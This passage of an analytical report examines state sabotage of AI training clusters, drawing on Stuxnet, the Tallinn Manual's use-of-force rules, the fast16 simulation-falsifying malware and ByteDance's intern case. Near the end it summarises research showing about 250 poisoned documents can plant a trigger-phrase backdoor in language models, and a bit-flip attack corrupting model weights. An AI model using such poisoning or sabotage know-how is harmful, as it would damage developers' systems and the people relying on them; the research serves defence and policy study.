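| November 2009 | 6 | 12 | 0 | 24 |
| January 2010 | 6 | 1 | 11 | 23 |
| May 2010 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 24 |
| August 2010 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 23 |

Between November 2009 and the end of January 2010, Iran disconnected centrifuges in 11 cascades, which held 1,804 machines. Albright and colleagues infer that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges because they had broken, a little over a tenth of all those installed. Ordinary wear does not explain so many failures, since about 5,900 centrifuges were spinning in November and, at a failure rate of ten per cent a year, roughly 150 of them would have failed in three months.

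Stuxnet is a plausible cause of the centrifuge failures in module A26, but the evidence is circumstantial. The module may instead have contained a batch of badly made centrifuges, although that would not easily explain why they ran for so long before failing together. Albright's institute could not confirm that Natanz used the two makes of drive equipment that the code checked for. The timing is also uncertain. The number of cascades enriching in A26 had begun to fall by August 2009, at most a few months after the release of the worm's second version, and nobody has established when the worm reached the plant.

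### The dispute over its effect

*Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka 2013) disputes the view that Stuxnet was a major setback for Iran. Ivanka Barzashka, then at King's College London, re-examined the IAEA's data and found the evidence of the worm's impact "circumstantial and inconclusive". In her view, the 2009 version was neither very effective nor well timed, and Iran may even have gained from it. Ynetnews reported that she told the British press that Iran's ability to install more centrifuges "was not hindered" and that its enrichment capacity had grown. An attack that does little damage but prompts the victim to look for malware could leave the victim better off.

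Albright's institute was less dismissive in February 2011. In an analysis quoted by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, it called the effect significant because the attack had unsettled the Iranians, delayed the plant's expansion and used up centrifuges that were in limited supply. But the institute conceded that Stuxnet "did not stop it or even delay the continued buildup" of low-enriched uranium, the plant's product.

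The two sides draw on the same inspection reports but emphasize different measures. A count of replaced centrifuges shows damage, but it misses any machine that Iran replaced between two reports, and it does not show what caused the damage or how much the loss mattered to Iran. Langner estimates that in the summer of 2010 Iran was operating about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in stock. Those figures match the IAEA's count of cascades that were and were not enriching, so the "stock" was probably idle machines already installed in the halls, some of them possibly faulty. Iran still had plenty of machines to draw on, and IAEA records show that hundreds of new ones arrived to replace those lost, according to Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011), a digest of newspaper reports.

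Monthly output is a closer measure of what Iran wanted from the plant. It rose markedly between November 2009 and February 2010, the months in which A26 failed, and then held steady. This does not rule out real damage, because operators can keep output up by carefully tending the good cascades or feeding in more gas while other machines break. Between February and August 2010, Iran did use more gas for each kilogram of product. Albright and Walrond (2011), in *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz*, found that output later reached about 150 kilograms a month, but only because Iran ran disproportionately more centrifuges. The falling efficiency does not prove sabotage, since the IR-1 had always performed at half its potential or worse.

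The size of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile is the least useful measure of Stuxnet's effect. The stockpile grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, according to the Cato Institute, but any production adds to a stockpile, so it would have grown even if Stuxnet had halved production.

The assessment also depends on which dates are compared. Ynetnews describes a rise in the number of working machines since August 2010, when the worst was already over. In the year before that, the number of cascades enriching fell from 28 to 23. The institute's claim of a delayed expansion fits this period better than Barzashka's claim that nothing held Iran back, though the data don't establish how much of the delay Stuxnet caused. Iran probably lost about a thousand machines and perhaps a year of growth in capacity to the operation, with no visible loss of output. Langner estimates a two-year setback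 but acknowledges that the actual outcome at the plant is unclear.

He doubts that a more violent attack would have achieved more. Iran was building its stockpile slowly and already knew how to mass-produce centrifuges, so he estimates that even destroying every operating machine would have set Iran back no more than the same two years. Pakistan lost 4,000 centrifuges to an earthquake in 1981 and still built a bomb.

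### What it cost to attack and to defend

Slayton estimates in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) that the attackers probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars on Stuxnet, while Iran spent only tens of millions on its defence. Langner's analysis suggests that some of the attackers' money went on testing. The code was too intricate to work without thorough tests, which must have required a working cascade of IR-1s filled with real uranium hexafluoride, because empty centrifuges behave differently.

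Rebecca Slayton's figures contradict the common belief that cyberspace favours the attacker, and she argues that neither side has a general advantage. The balance depends on how well each opponent manages complex technology and how ambitious its goals are. Attackers lose much of their edge when they try to damage physical equipment instead of stealing or disrupting information. Slayton also weighs an operation's cost against its value to the attacker, so an expensive operation can still be worthwhile. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), a review that cites her work, notes that scholars appear to lean towards the view that attackers have the advantage but have reached no consensus.

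*Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (Lindsay, 2013) argues that weapons like Stuxnet are so complex that they slightly increase the power of strong states over weak ones, when many had expected the reverse. It also finds that states are most drawn to cyber operations when deterrence is working, because they fear the consequences of an open attack. On this view, Stuxnet was a substitute for a war that the states behind it wanted to avoid. That supports the idea that governments would try to sabotage a rival's AI project before bombing it. The paper gives less support to the idea that such sabotage would work between equals, and the United States and China are much closer in skill than the United States and Iran were.

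### A centrifuge hall and a training cluster

Few states operated centrifuges like Iran's IR-1, so the attackers needed a rare test plant. Langner expected later attackers to prefer standardised targets for this reason. GPUs are commercial products, so a government could rehearse sabotaging a training cluster on the same chips, although it would still have to learn about the owner's software and the layout of its power and cooling. Replacing destroyed hardware could also be harder for an AI developer than it was for Iran. Iran made its own centrifuges and had thousands standing idle, whereas a developer may depend on imported chips whose supply the saboteur's allies might control.

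Destroying AI chips would be harder than destroying centrifuges. Stuxnet used ordinary control commands to push thin rotors, already spinning near their limit, to breaking point. A GPU has no such part, and it slows down or switches itself off when it overheats. To do lasting physical damage, an attacker would probably have to go through the power or cooling equipment, which has its own protective devices.

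Stuxnet could also work slowly because its damage accumulated. Each round of stress shortened the life of the rotors, and a cracked rotor could not be restored from a backup. A training run that resumes from a checkpoint has no lasting damage, so the tenth interruption does no more harm than the first.

Frequent natural faults would help hide interference with a cluster, as they did at Natanz, where rotors routinely broke. But the Iranians depended on a few instruments that the attackers controlled, whereas an AI company can compare the results of a run with those of earlier models. The Iranians also had trouble getting outside help because some of their equipment was smuggled. A former member of Iran's computer emergency team told Langner that in 2010 the team did no testing of its own and followed his published findings instead. An AI company can call in its chip supplier or a security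 firm the same day.

A private company is easier to get into than an isolated state plant. It has employees who work remotely, outside suppliers and often customers on the same network, so a saboteur might not need someone to carry the malware in. A live connection might also let the attacker call the operation off, which Stuxnet's operators could not do. But the same connection lets defenders monitor the whole system and distribute a repair quickly. If the owner responds by cutting a cluster off from the internet, the Natanz case suggests that attackers would get in through the contractors who maintain its cooling and power.

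Time probably matters most. A year's delay changed little for Iran, which was in no hurry, but in AI it could reverse the six-month American lead that Wildeford and Delaney describe. The Stuxnet campaign, however, lasted at least three years, and modest changes to the cascades were enough to disable its first weapon. AI developers replace their chips and rewrite their training software far more often than Iran rebuilt its cascades, so an attack prepared at that pace might be obsolete before anyone could use it.

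## The Tallinn Manual: when disabling a training cluster is a use of force

Stuxnet damaged machinery, but a saboteur could halt a training run without damaging anything. This difference matters in law because the UN Charter's drafters had armies and bombs in mind when they banned the use of force. The Tallinn Manual explains which cyber operations fall under that ban, and many governments have since adopted its answer.

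### Scale, effects and eight factors

Rule 68 of the Tallinn Manual's second edition applies the UN Charter's ban on the use of force to cyber operations. Under Rule 69, a cyber operation is a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would be one. Rule 70 covers threats, and Rule 71 covers self-defence against an armed attack. *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum* (Schmitt and Pakkam, 2024), a survey of how states interpret the law on resorting to force, reports that the manual's experts kept these rules from the first edition without changing their substance.

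The experts took the phrase "scale and effects" from the Nicaragua judgment, which used it to identify armed attacks. Since every armed attack is also a use of force, they thought the same criteria could identify both, with a higher threshold for an armed attack. The International Court of Justice held in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons that the UN Charter's rules cover any use of force, whatever the weapon, so wrecking equipment through its control system is no more lawful than wrecking it with explosives.

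The experts found the extremes easy to classify. An operation that injures people or damages objects is a use of force unless the harm is trivial. Economic and political pressure is not, because the states that drafted the Charter in 1945 considered a proposal to include economic coercion and rejected it. The difficulty lies in between. The Nicaragua court had treated arming and training rebels as force, although handing over weapons does not itself injure anyone, so the experts concluded that force need not cause damage directly. They could not say which non-destructive operations qualify because governments had hardly addressed the question. Instead they listed eight factors that governments would probably consider, building on a shorter list that Schmitt had published in 1999:

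- Severity. Physical harm is enough by itself, and mere inconvenience never is. Between the two, an operation is graver the more it affects a state's critical interests and the longer its effects last.
- Immediacy. Governments are more alarmed by sudden harm, because slow harm leaves time to negotiate. A cluster that stops tonight is more likely to qualify than a model that disappoints its owner in six months.
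- Directness. An operation is more likely to qualify if few steps separate it from the harm, as with an explosion. Economic sanctions work through markets and take much longer.
- Invasiveness. Breaking into a well-guarded system is more serious than breaking into an open one, so a laboratory that improves its security also makes any intrusion graver. Spying, however invasive, is not force.
- Measurability. Governments can judge an operation more easily if they can put a figure on its effects, such as the share of servers disabled.
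- Military character. A connection with military operations makes it more likely that governments will see force.
- State involvement. An operation by a state's own agencies is more likely to qualify than one by hackers whom it loosely supports.
- Presumptive legality. International law permits what it does not forbid, including propaganda and economic pressure, so an operation that resembles these is less likely to qualify.

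These factors are predictions about how governments will react, not legal requirements, and only severity can decide a case on its own. A government might also consider the political climate, the attacker's record and the nature of the target.

Covert sabotage scores low on most of the list. It works slowly and indirectly, its effects are hard to measure, and nobody can be sure that a state was involved. Making an operation hard to notice therefore makes it less likely to count as force, but secrecy doesn't help if equipment breaks, as the experts' judgement of Stuxnet shows.

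### The verdict on Stuxnet

Schmitt told The Washington Times (2013) that the experts unanimously regarded Stuxnet as an act of force. They disagreed on whether its effects were severe enough to make it an armed attack.

The experts' division is a little surprising. In the commentary to the first edition, they agreed that any use of force that damages or destroys property is grave enough to be an armed attack, and on that wording about a thousand broken centrifuges should have qualified. But elsewhere in the commentary they indicate that the harm must be "significant", and presumably they disagreed about whether Iran's losses were. Even those who considered the sabotage an armed attack left open the possibility that it was justified as anticipatory self-defence, meaning force used to forestall an attack that has not yet begun.

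The disagreement matters for what Iran could lawfully have done in return. In Arms Control Law's *Stuxnet an “Act of Force” Against Iran*, the legal scholar Dan Joyner argues that Stuxnet was unlawful force but not an armed attack. Iran could therefore have taken countermeasures, but not responded with a Stuxnet of its own, because that would also have been force. Joyner thinks that closing the Strait of Hormuz would have been disproportionate, but that Iran could have seized some American and Israeli merchant ships as reparation, stopping once the two states complied with the law. He says this would have been very unwise.

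Marco Roscini, another specialist in the field, replied that Iran had a more basic problem, since the evidence against the United States and Israel was circumstantial and Iran itself had claimed that the damage was slight. Joyner thought that American officials' admissions to the press had firmly established the two countries' involvement. Roscini's point about the damage applies directly to AI. A government that wants to respond lawfully to the sabotage of a cluster must admit that the sabotage worked, but it and the company may not want to reveal how far the project has fallen behind.

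### How governments have responded

When the first edition appeared, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, complained to The Washington Times that the manual was "way ahead of practice". Governments have since accepted much of it. In 2013, 2015 and 2021, groups of governmental experts at the UN, each including all five permanent members of the Security Council, agreed that the Charter applies to cyber operations. NATO adopted the scale-and-effects test in its cyber doctrine in 2020, and the 55 members of the African Union adopted the test in January 2024. Schmitt and Pakkam found no state that objects to it.

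Those who agree on the test still disagree about its results. *Use of Force in Cyberspace* (2024), a Congressional Research Service briefing for American legislators, reports that as of June 2024 there were no internationally accepted criteria for deciding when a cyberattack amounts to an armed attack. The main disagreement is over operations that do serious harm without physical damage.

France and Norway go furthest in counting such operations as force. France said in 2019 that it might count an operation as force depending on who carried it out, how deeply they intruded, what effects they intended and what they targeted. One of its examples is breaking into military systems to weaken French defences. France would even treat an operation as an armed attack if the economic damage were significant enough, for instance if it were likely to paralyse whole sectors of the economy. Norway said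 in 2021 that severe disruption to the functioning of the state could be force, and gave sabotage of power grids, telecommunications and banks as examples.

The Dutch government is more tentative, saying it "cannot be ruled out" that an operation with a very serious financial or economic impact is a use of force. Italy calls it controversial to treat a mere loss of functionality as force, but adds that modern societies' dependence on computers could justify doing so when essential services stop. Germany looks at an operation's effects rather than its means, and would consider how severe and immediate the effects are and how well organised the operation was. It does not say whether purely economic harm could be enough.

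The American and Israeli statements focus on physical consequences. The United States compares the damage with what a bomb or missile would do, and its standard examples are a nuclear meltdown, a dam opened above a town and aircraft crashing after air traffic control fails. Israel's example is hacking a railway to make trains collide. Neither country has necessarily excluded other kinds of harm. Schmitt's Lieber Institute article cites a 2022 handbook for the American naval services that repeats all eight of the Manual's factors, which would make little sense if only physical damage mattered.

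Russia and China joined the UN consensus that the Charter applies, but it is much less clear which cyber operations they would consider a use of force. Fifteen states, including Russia but not China, set out their views in the United Nations' *Official compendium of voluntary national contributions* (2021), although China took part in the group of experts that invited the contributions. Schmitt and Pakkam cite no statement by either government in their discussion of the force threshold. An American official planning to sabotage a Chinese cluster would therefore have less basis for predicting China's reaction than France's.

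These statements also go further than state practice. Brazil observed that no state had yet claimed that a cyberattack breached the ban. The governments that would count non-destructive operations as force give examples such as banks and power grids, whose failure the whole population would notice, but few people outside the company would notice if a training run stopped.

States also still disagree about whether a loss of functionality makes a cyber operation an "attack" in wartime, according to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute. A state can take a different position on whether such an operation is a use of force in peacetime.

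### The American view of self-defence

The United States holds that any unlawful use of force permits self-defence. No other state has publicly adopted this position for cyber operations, and Schmitt and Pakkam call it an outlier.

The position makes sabotage riskier. A foreign government might burn out some chips in an American cluster, judge that the damage fell short of an armed attack, and expect sanctions or a cyber operation in return. But US officials who concluded that the damage was a use of force would also conclude that the United States could respond with force, including missiles. Governments agree that self-defence need not use the same means as the attack. Poland points out that the right of self-defence would otherwise be illusory against an attacker that barely depends on computers.

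Any forcible response must be necessary, meaning that nothing milder would effectively stop or prevent the attack, and it must be no greater than defence requires. These conditions are hard to meet after a single act of sabotage that is already over, because a forcible response then looks like punishment. The United States would have to argue that more attacks were coming, which would be easier if the attacker had publicly promised to keep disabling AI projects.

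America's allies might not agree that an armed attack had taken place. The mutual defence clause of the North Atlantic Treaty requires one, and most of the allies that have stated a position hold that not every use of force qualifies. The United States could end up claiming a right of self-defence that its allies did not recognise and had no duty to support.

### Three operations against one cluster

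Suppose a state's military hackers break into a private company's training cluster in another country. They might disable the cooling so that thousands of chips burn out, halt the cluster for a week without breaking anything, or slow training by a few per cent. The table gives the probable legal classification of each operation.

| | Chips burnt out | Cluster halted for a week | Training slowed by a few per cent |
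|---|---|---|---|
| Violation of sovereignty | Yes, for states that treat sovereignty as a rule | Disputed | Probably not |
| Prohibited intervention | Yes | Yes, if it coerces the state | Hard to establish |
| Use of force | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Armed attack | Disputed; yes on the American view | Very unlikely | No |
| Strongest lawful response | Force if it is an armed attack, otherwise countermeasures | Countermeasures if it is unlawful | Usually retorsion |

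Burning out the chips is the clearest case of a use of force. This would be difficult because GPUs have built-in protection against heat, but an attacker who succeeded by disabling the cooling could not argue that the heat, rather than the operation, did the damage. The experts consider all reasonably foreseeable consequences when they judge whether an operation is an armed attack, and overheating is the purpose of disabling the cooling. They also regard every use of force as coercive, so the operation would be a prohibited intervention too. Private ownership of the chips would not excuse the attacker. Iran's declaration on cyber operations, for example, protects vital national infrastructure whether it is publicly or privately owned.

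It is harder to say whether burning out the chips amounts to an armed attack. The experts could not agree whether destroying a thousand centrifuges did, but a large cluster would cost far more to replace than those obsolete IR-1 machines. The International Court of Justice has indicated that an attack on a single military platform or installation might qualify. France's exception for limited or reversible effects would not apply, because a burnt-out chip cannot be repaired.

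The week-long halt scores high on most of the factors. It is immediate and direct, and the owner can state exactly how many days it has lost, but its severity is low. The experts think a temporary denial of service is unlikely to be force even if highly invasive, and they agree that brief interruptions of non-essential services are not armed attacks. France might still consider the halt a use of force if the cluster was training a model for the armed forces, and Norway or Italy might if the data centre also supported banks or other essential services.

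The experts also agreed that a series of related incidents by the same attacker may together amount to an armed attack, even if none would alone. A state that halted a cluster every week for six months could not expect each halt to be judged separately. The victim would still have to persuade other governments that lost time, without damage, is the kind of harm that can amount to an armed attack.

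Slowing training by a few per cent would usually fall outside all the prohibitions. A slowdown that small is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation, and a government that doesn't know about it can hardly claim that anyone coerced it. The classification would change if the attacker slowed the run by corrupting its calculations and the finished model foreseeably injured people.

The law therefore gives attackers the most freedom to carry out operations that cause only short delays. If a cluster resumes from its checkpoints after a week, the project has lost about a week. To delay the project by months, the attacker must destroy hardware, which is a use of force, or keep interrupting the work, which may become one. Erasing the model weights could cause a longer delay without breaking a machine, but governments disagree about whether data counts as an object that can be damaged.

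### Threatening sabotage

In its 1996 opinion, the International Court of Justice reasoned that under the Charter's ban on threats of force, a state may declare itself ready to use force only if using that force would be lawful. Rule 70 applies this to cyber operations, so a state may not threaten an operation that would be an unlawful use of force.

The experts' commentary on threats of force is directly relevant to MAIM. In their view, a state makes a threat when its leader announces that it will attack, even if the announcement is conditional, but not when it merely acquires the means to do so. They do not require a specific demand, although Japan's definition of a threat includes one. They could not agree on whether a leader who has the means but clearly does not intend to act is making a threat, so a government could not safely assume that an obvious bluff was lawful.

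Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make their escalation ladder known. A government that publicly promised to wreck the cooling systems of any data centre engaged in autonomous AI research would be threatening force. If it promised only to interrupt training runs, it would probably not be threatening force, though it might be threatening an unlawful intervention. But the published ladder also includes physical attacks on data centres, so a state that endorsed the whole ladder would be announcing that it might bomb them.

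Keeping the capability secret avoids the legal problem but does not deter the rival. A government could let the rival's spies discover its preparations, but this could still count as a threat because the experts recognise implied threats. It is legally safest to threaten only self-defence. The 2022 suggestion was that AI powers should deter attacks on their own essential infrastructure by promising to retaliate. That promise would be lawful if the attacks were armed attacks and the retaliation stayed within the limits of self-defence, but it would protect only a state's own AI project and would not stop a rival's.

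### Lawful grounds for sabotage

A threat to sabotage a cluster is lawful if the sabotage itself would be. The simplest legal basis is the consent of the state where the cluster is located, which may not be the company's home state. If an American company trained a model in the Gulf, the host government could let a third state shut the cluster down without breaching the UN Charter's ban on force, even if the company objected. Governments could also consent in advance by treaty, and an international "off switch" like the one Barnett and Scher describe would probably have to work this way. They would have to agree to the treaty before a race to build superintelligence began, because no government would consent to sabotage once it was racing.

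Security Council authorization is harder to obtain because the United States and China are permanent members and can veto any resolution against themselves. The Council could authorize action against a project in a smaller country that neither wanted to protect.

Some states accept anticipatory self-defence against an imminent armed attack. Australia's version of the test, which it quotes in the United Nations compendium, seems the most helpful to a saboteur. Under it, a state may act before it is attacked if the attacker is clearly committed to an armed attack and the state would otherwise lose its last chance to defend itself effectively. Supporters of MAIM could argue that the period just before a rival achieves superintelligence is that last chance. They would still have to show that the rival was committed to an attack, and training a model is no more proof of that than building a powerful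 army is. A state that claims self-defence must also report its actions to the Security Council, so it could not keep the sabotage covert without breaching the Charter.

Countermeasures are the most promising legal basis for sabotage that falls short of force, but they are lawful only in response to a breach of international law, and training a powerful model is not a breach. A fearful government might invoke a state's duty not to knowingly let its territory be used to harm other states. That would be hard before any harm had occurred, because the Manual's experts disagreed about whether the duty covers acts that haven't happened yet.

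A treaty limiting training runs would supply the missing obligation. If a party exceeded the limit, another could interrupt the offending run as a countermeasure, but it would have to satisfy several conditions:

- It must normally call on the offender to stop before it acts, unless the matter is urgent.
- It must choose a response proportionate to the breach and, as far as possible, one with reversible effects. Halting a run that can resume from a checkpoint fits this well.
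- On the majority view, it must stop once the breach ends, so it could not continue as punishment.
- It may not use force, which rules out burning out the chips. A minority of the experts would have allowed limited force in response to force short of an armed attack, but exceeding a training limit is not force at all.

The warning requirement makes covert sabotage harder to hide, because an offender that has received a formal complaint will suspect the complainant when its cluster fails. But a countermeasure may also bring about compliance directly, so halting the training run could achieve this even if the offender refused to stop it.

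The treaty would have to require governments to control the companies on their territory. Otherwise, a private laboratory could exceed the limit without any state violating the treaty, and the other parties would have no breach to respond to.

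## fast16 and ByteDance: corrupting a computation without stopping it

A saboteur can leave a rival's computers running and falsify what they calculate. Supporters of MAIM suggest something similar when they propose degrading a training run so that the finished model performs worse than its owner expected. Stuxnet also produced false numbers, but only to hide the damage it was doing to centrifuges. Producing false numbers was the whole purpose of fast16, a malicious program from 2005. Falsifying results might not legally count as damage, but it could still set a weapons programme or an AI company back by months.

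### Falsified simulations

The name fast16 became public in April 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA). One leaked file listed software that NSA operators might find on a computer they had broken into, with advice on whether it was friendly or a reason to withdraw. The entry for fast16 read "Nothing to see here – carry on". The Hacker News (2026) reports that a sample was uploaded to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal in October 2016, while Kim Zetter's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* (Zetter Zero Day) dates the upload a year later. Hardly any antivirus products recognised it.

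Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne found the sample in 2019 but could not work out its purpose. He and Vitaly Kamluk published an analysis in April 2026, SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026). The program spread between Windows computers on the same network, but did not install itself if it found any of 18 security products. On each infected machine, one component checked programs as they loaded. When it found certain sequences of instructions, it changed them in memory, so that the altered program ran as usual but some of its results were wrong.

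An engineer who distrusts a result will often repeat the calculation on another computer. fast16 had probably infected that computer too, so the second result would match the first. SentinelOne notes that a calculation on a truly separate system would have exposed the error.

To identify the targets, SentinelOne turned the malware's 101 recognition rules into search patterns and ran them against a large collection of software from the period. Fewer than ten files matched two or more rules. The best matches were LS-DYNA 970, which simulates crashes and explosions, PKPM, a Chinese program for structural engineering, and MOHID, which models the movement of water. In an independent analysis, *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026), Reversemode also favoured LS-DYNA but admitted having no solid evidence. The analysis did reconstruct how the malware falsified values. It left values below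 a threshold unchanged, reduced those above it linearly, and returned a fixed number for those beyond a second threshold.

Symantec, whose researchers had earlier analyzed Stuxnet, answered most of the remaining questions in May 2026. Symantec's *Fast16* confirms LS-DYNA as a target and adds AUTODYN, a similar program. The malware interfered only with full-scale simulations of high explosives, and only once the simulated material became as dense as uranium does inside an imploding bomb. An infected computer would therefore have given the right answer to someone simulating a car crash, or to an engineer testing the software on a routine problem.

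These findings undercut a more alarming interpretation by a Chinese security firm. Antiy's *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities* treats all three of SentinelOne's candidates as real targets and warns of bridges and dams failing years after engineers design them with bad numbers. It describes the errors as tiny, often beyond the fifth or sixth significant digit. But Symantec found that an ordinary bridge calculation would not trigger the tampering, and that the errors could grow very large. In one variant, the reported stress fell steadily towards 1 per cent of its true value as compression increased. Symantec acknowledges that some of the rules may match other programs.

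### Authorship and target

Nobody has admitted to making fast16. Its makers compiled the main components in July and August 2005. SentinelOne found traces of an old-fashioned system for tracking changes to code, which suggests engineers trained in long-running government or military projects. The knowledge of weapons physics needed to write the program suggests the same. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, calls it "almost certainly state-sponsored, probably US in origin" in Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026). SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* reports only that the United States may have developed it.

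The caution is justified, because the case for American authorship depends heavily on the leaked NSA list. The list shows that the agency knew about fast16 and wanted its operators to leave it alone, but the agency would presumably have given the same instruction if the program belonged to an ally such as Israel. When reporters for NPR's *Can computer hackers get inside your mind?* asked for comment, the NSA and the CIA said they had nothing to offer, and the Israeli military did not reply.

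The evidence for an Iranian target is also circumstantial, though fairly strong. David Albright of the Institute for Science and International Security told Zetter Zero Day that the timing, the access required and the focus on uranium all point to Iran, but that he could not exclude North Korea or possibly Syria. He said academic publications show that Iranians were using both LS-DYNA and AUTODYN at the time. Several accounts also cite a review by the Institute for Science and International Security (2024) of Iranian computer modelling that probably violated the 2015 nuclear agreement, but the studies it examined are recent and reveal little about 2005.

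The dates are also a problem, because American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons work in 2003, two years before fast16 was compiled. Israeli and German agencies believed that Iran had resumed the work in 2005. Albright thinks it continued on a much smaller scale, with computer simulations but no physical tests. If he is right, simulations were most of what remained to sabotage, and the engineers had no experiments to check them against.

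Fast16 and Stuxnet were roughly contemporaries. SentinelOne describes fast16 as at least five years older, but as Antiy points out, that is true only if one counts from Stuxnet's discovery in 2010. Stuxnet's makers were registering internet domains for it in November 2005 and had it running in Iran by 2007. If the same states made both programs, they were attacking Iran's bomb design and its production of bomb fuel at the same time.

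Antiy also considers the publication of the analysis during a war between the United States and Iran to be American psychological warfare. Guerrero-Saade told NPR that he had contacted American and Israeli intelligence beforehand and received no objection. The agencies may have welcomed the publicity, or may have stopped caring about a program that cannot run on any version of Windows since Windows 7.

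### What the engineers probably saw

It is uncertain in which direction fast16 misled its victims. Symantec's researchers told Zetter Zero Day that it reported too little pressure in the uranium core, so that a working design appeared to fail, but their written analysis leaves the direction open. When they tested one variant, the simulated material was compressed more than it should have been, which could make a bad design look good. Both are possible because a simulation uses the results of each step to calculate the next. If the program reuses a false number instead of only showing it on a graph, everything calculated after it can shift in another direction.

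Symantec also suspects that specialists would have noticed inconsistencies, since the malware changed some values and left related ones alone. There is a hint of this in the code, which includes rules for up to ten versions of the simulation software. The attackers seem to have added rules for at least one older version after those for a newer one. The engineers may have blamed the latest release for their strange results and gone back to the previous one, and the attackers may then have added rules for that version too. Symantec calls this evidence anecdotal. If this interpretation is correct, though, the victims knew something was wrong but misidentified the cause, and the attackers knew that they had switched versions.

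Albright believes the main effect was wasted time and lower morale, and he doubts that the false results ever affected hardware. SentinelOne had mentioned catastrophic damage to equipment as a possibility. Albright's view is more plausible because, by his account, the programme was no longer conducting physical tests. Nobody outside the target country knows how much time it lost, if any. Guerrero-Saade is sure that someone deployed fast16, because otherwise he would not have found it, but that does not prove it ever altered a result that mattered.

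An attacker who wanted to do the same to a training cluster would need similar knowledge of the software and steady intelligence about changes to it, which are even more frequent at an AI company. The attacker would do better with an insider.

### The ByteDance intern

According to ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, an insider interfered with its model training. In October 2024, rumours spread on Chinese social media that an intern had badly damaged the company's large language model. Wency Chen reported in the South China Morning Post that ByteDance then confirmed it had dismissed an intern in August for "maliciously interfering" with a training project. Digital Watch's *ByteDance sues former intern for $1.1 Million* reports that the company rejected rumours of losses involving millions of dollars and thousands of GPUs.

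The company sued the former intern, Tian Keyu, in a Beijing court that November. According to TechNode (2024), it accused him of tampering with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how the company had allocated resources. The code was for a research project in the team that develops technology for ByteDance's commercial products, and the company maintained that its official projects and other business were unaffected. It asked for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Chinese companies often sue employees, but Insurance Journal (2024) notes that a suit against an intern, and for so much money, was unusual.

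No judgment or settlement appears to be public, so these remain one party's allegations. Tian is a capable researcher. According to Yicai Global, a paper on image generation with Tian as first author won an award in December 2024 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. ByteDance had published the paper with Peking University.

The case shows how little an insider needs. Fast16's makers had to understand a foreign laboratory's software from the outside and get past its defences. The intern already had permission to use the cluster and, on ByteDance's account, misused it. The alleged tampering went on for up to two months before the company dismissed him, which is a long time in a training project. But ByteDance did discover it and attributed it to him. A resentful intern has little reason to be careful, and an agent instructed to do only slight damage might have gone undetected for longer. If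 the $1.1 million claim covered only computing time, at $2 an hour for each chip, it would pay for a thousand chips for about 23 days. That is a serious loss for a research team but a minor one for ByteDance.

### Poisoned data and flipped bits

Researchers have tested other ways to spoil a model under controlled conditions, including contaminating its training data. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, on data that included a small number of contaminated documents. These documents taught the models to produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared in their input. About 250 documents were enough at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. This contradicted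 what developers had generally assumed, that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the data and that larger data sets would therefore be safer.

For the largest model, 250 documents made up less than 0.0002 per cent of the training text. An attacker could publish that many on the open web and wait for a developer to collect them. But the poisoned models behaved normally until they encountered the phrase, so the attack would not have delayed a project or made its model less capable in general. The largest model tested was also much smaller than the leading ones. Developers train those further after the initial run, which may weaken or remove the planted behaviour.

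An attacker can also alter a finished model in a chip's memory. In *GPUHammer* (2025), Lin, Qu and Saileshwar of the University of Toronto adapted an older attack on ordinary computer memory, in which a program reads some memory cells so often that neighbouring ones change value. They produced eight such errors, known as bit flips, on an Nvidia A6000 graphics card. One well-placed flip cut the accuracy of an image-recognition model from about 80 per cent to less than 1 per cent. This is possible because computers store a number partly as an exponent, and flipping one bit of it can make a tiny weight enormous.

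This attack poses a limited threat to a training cluster. The attacker had to run a program on the same card as the victim, which can happen when a cloud provider shares a card between customers but should not happen in a cluster devoted to one training run. The card's owner can stop the attack by switching on error-correcting memory, which slows the card by up to a tenth. The researchers expected newer data-centre chips to resist the attack because they correct errors within the memory itself. The experiment damaged models that were already trained. During training, a weight that suddenly became enormous would probably wreck the run's results at once, and the operators would go back to a checkpoint.

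### Errors that operators already look for

Hardware can also corrupt calculations without an attacker. A slightly defective chip may multiply two numbers incorrectly and report no fault. Engineers call this silent data corruption, and operators of large clusters have spent several years learning to detect it.

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes the company's system, which watches for crashes, stalls and abnormal results, and quickly removes suspect machines before establishing exactly what is wrong with them. In a three-month training job on 9,600 GPUs, it kept the cluster doing useful work 97 per cent of the time.

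In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied how undetected errors affect a model. They obtained machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn from service because they miscalculated, and ran the same training on them and on healthy machines, controlling the software so that any difference had to come from the hardware. Most of the errors were small at each step, but the faulty machines sometimes produced noticeably different weights, and in some cases the model's error rate suddenly jumped. Small errors can therefore accumulate unnoticed, which could help a saboteur, although the resulting weights are not necessarily worse. Training partly corrects for earlier errors because each step measures the model's current mistakes, whatever caused them.

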